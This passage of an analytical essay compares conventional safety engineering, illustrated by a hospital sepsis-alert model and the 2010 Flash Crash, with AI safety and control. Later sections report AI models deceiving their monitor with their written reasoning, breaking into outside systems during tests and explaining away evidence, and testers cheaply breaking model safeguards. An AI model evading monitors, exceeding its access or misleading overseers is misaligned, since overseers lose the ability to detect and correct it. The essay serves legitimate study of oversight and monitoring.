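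A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients measured how much this mattered. The researchers calculated how often the software scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports 87% for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture.

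Hospitals needed constraints too. They should have tested the software on their own patients and limited alerts to a number that staff could check. In Singh's evaluation, the software sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, about 180 would trigger alerts, and roughly 22 of those would have sepsis. Another 44 patients with sepsis would trigger no alert, because the software missed two thirds of cases.

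According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the software to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But if the software was safe only when carefully adjusted to each hospital, someone had to make sure hospitals did this. Epic instead gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms, according to a STAT investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

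The last missing constraint was outside supervision. The FDA had not reviewed the software, and nobody had to tell a central body if a faulty prediction delayed a patient's treatment. Conditions also changed after installation. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals when the pandemic began, even though they had fewer patients.

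Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82–92% of the time, compared with 65–84% for the old one. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Staff would also have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

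The rules on which medical software counts as a device remain somewhat unsettled. The FDA's January 2026 guidance still counts sepsis alarms as medical devices, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers. But Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes that the FDA no longer treats "time-critical decision making" as enough by itself to make software a device under one of its tests.

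Ordinary safety engineering can explain all of these failures and suggest a remedy for each, partly because everyone agrees that untreated sepsis is bad. *From Silos to Systems* points out that engineers have traditionally used Leveson's method where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and people disagree about what it should refuse to do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which favours the method, still lists its usefulness for AI as an open question.

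### How the Flash Crash fed on itself

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 had both of Perrow's features. An investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. The firm set it to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. If trading rose from 30,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, for example, the program would go from selling 2,700 a minute to 5,400.

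At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day, and shares in a few large companies briefly sold for a cent. The contracts stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in them for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Prosecutors later charged a British trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

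Existing circuit breakers, which halt the whole market after a very large fall, had not tripped. Within weeks, regulators added breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if a price moved 10% in five minutes. The new rule didn't require anyone to find the program responsible or predict the next one. But Perrow's warning about safety devices was relevant on August 24, 2015, when exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times under a later version of the rule. The pauses made it harder to price funds that held the affected shares.

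In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the automatic trading halts introduced after the Flash Crash as an example of regulators responding to a new danger from automation. They recommend similar halts for AI systems. These work best when stopping is safe and all the activity passes through one or a few places, as share trading does through exchanges. A company can pause an agent that is writing a report without much harm, but pausing one that is balancing a power grid could cause a blackout. If agents from hundreds of companies are trading messages over the internet, there is no central exchange where they can all be stopped.

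### How much AI safety research is ordinary engineering?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is already closer to older engineering than its reputation suggests. They worry that people who associate the field with human extinction will stay out of it or resist sensible precautions. To find out what researchers work on, they searched two large databases of academic papers for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, then read and filtered the results, leaving 383.

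Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrongly labelled data that make a classifier fail. Others dealt with poor monitoring, badly specified requirements, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction or tampering with its own reward, and included a few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare most of this work to established concerns in aviation, nuclear power and computer security. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety research, though they don't want to diminish work on existential risk.

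The review's method made this conclusion somewhat more likely. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. The review also left out online forums and most papers that had not passed peer review, where much of the work on misaligned AI appears. The search ended on November 1, 2023, before most experiments on deception by AI models. So the review shows that a large body of conventional AI safety research exists, but not what share of the field it makes up in 2026.

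A problem can also resemble an old one but need a different solution. Much of the research in the review makes a single component more reliable, but Leveson's central point is that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*. The paper welcomes the report's mention of system safety but argues that the field's dominant idea of safety is still too technical.

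### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor take Leveson's point further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their argument is mainly about misuse. A terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon could ask mostly ordinary questions about growing cells or buying equipment. To guarantee that it never helped, a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could help a propagandist by summarising true stories, which the propagandist would then put in a misleading context.

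Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They want testers to stop asking whether a model can be misused, since any model can be, and instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer that discovers a danger it can't fix has to admit that it is releasing a dangerous product.

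Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Evidence from July 2026 supports this. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions. Training and filtering by the developer can evidently make misuse harder.

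AI agents also weaken the argument about context. A chatbot that writes one email isn't given the link that a criminal will add, but an agent that runs the whole fraud has access to the fake website, the stolen passwords and the list of victims. Criminals with more skill can still divide the job among several agents, giving each only a harmless part, so defences such as email filters are still needed.

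### Guarding against spies

The more serious objection is that a capable misaligned AI system, pursuing aims of its own, might look for gaps in whatever constraints people put around it. A valve that sticks open doesn't react this way when an engineer adds a second valve to stop the water.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the limits of ordinary safety engineering by comparing computer security with counter-espionage. An ordinary company can protect itself fairly well with good passwords and spam filters, because its spam filter isn't working against it. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security too, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The group thinks people should treat a superintelligent adversary like a hostile intelligence service, and that the best defence is not to create such an adversary. It agrees that control is valuable while AI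 remains close to human ability, because it gives researchers time to find something better. It also accepts that such methods might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable.

Safety engineers have faced this problem with people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out behind such a door and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. Within days, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. Ordinary safety engineering could respond to a dangerous insider, but only after someone had included that hazard in the analysis.

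Multiple layers of protection also lose much of their value against an intelligent opponent. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together once in a million, but if a single trick defeats all three, they may fail together once in 100. Something like this happened on a small scale when Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning also persuaded the AI monitor meant to check it.

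But the spy analogy doesn't show that testing loyalty is enough. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying. Investigators caught him partly by matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official. AI developers have a great advantage over the CIA because they can copy a model, replay the same moment thousands of times and look at its internal activity. But they may also face a problem the CIA didn't have with Ames, because a superintelligent model might be much cleverer than they are.

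### What would each side fund?

A laboratory that followed Leveson and Dobbe would spend much of its safety budget on the setting in which people train, test and use models. It would hire safety engineers to list hazards and assign responsibility for each constraint. It would also fund incident reporting and make it safe for staff to admit mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would add techniques from computer security, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires and making its actions easy to reverse. They warn against having a person approve every action, because the person either approves without real scrutiny or loses out to a competitor with a faster and less safe process.

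A laboratory that shared the AI Futures Project's view would also pay for much of this, but would regard it as temporary. It would put more money into learning how training gives a model its aims, finding hidden aims, and designing tests that a model can't recognise as tests. It would want the results before building much more capable systems, which might mean delaying them.

The two budgets overlap most in monitoring, isolation and research on models' internal workings. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed are a good argument for all three, because nobody was watching live, the test machines had an open connection, and the models explained away evidence.

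The right balance between constraining a system and checking its aims and behaviour depends on what the system can do. A hospital alarm has no aims to hide, so looking for them would waste money. An agent that works for days with access to the internet needs both strong constraints and tests of its behaviour. If a system could defeat any constraint that people know how to build, its aims would matter most, and a laboratory that could not reliably check them would have a strong reason not to build it.

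### How ready are the monitors?

An AI monitor faces the same difficulty as the sepsis alarm because the events it must detect are rare. Suppose a monitor checked the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, six of which had entered outside systems. If it caught 90% of intrusions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, it would catch five of the six but also raise about 1,400 false alarms. For 12% of its alarms to be correct, as with the original sepsis software, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless run in 3,500.

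Laboratories can tolerate false alarms better than hospitals can, because a second AI system can review the alerts cheaply and pausing a test by mistake does little harm. Missed cases are more worrying. The monitor in the Mythos 5 case caught far more once researchers hid the model's reasoning from it, though that result doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise in harmless runs. Developers can't hide the reasoning from every monitor, because the reasoning may reveal a harmful plan.

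Methods that examine a model's internal activity could get around this problem, since they don't depend on what the model writes. In Dobbe's terms, they would let the people in control observe what they are controlling, which both system safety and alignment research require. So far these methods are more useful for adding evidence than for settling a question, as their weak results on Mythos 5 showed. A safety engineer would not certify a system on that evidence alone, but might still use it alongside stronger evidence.
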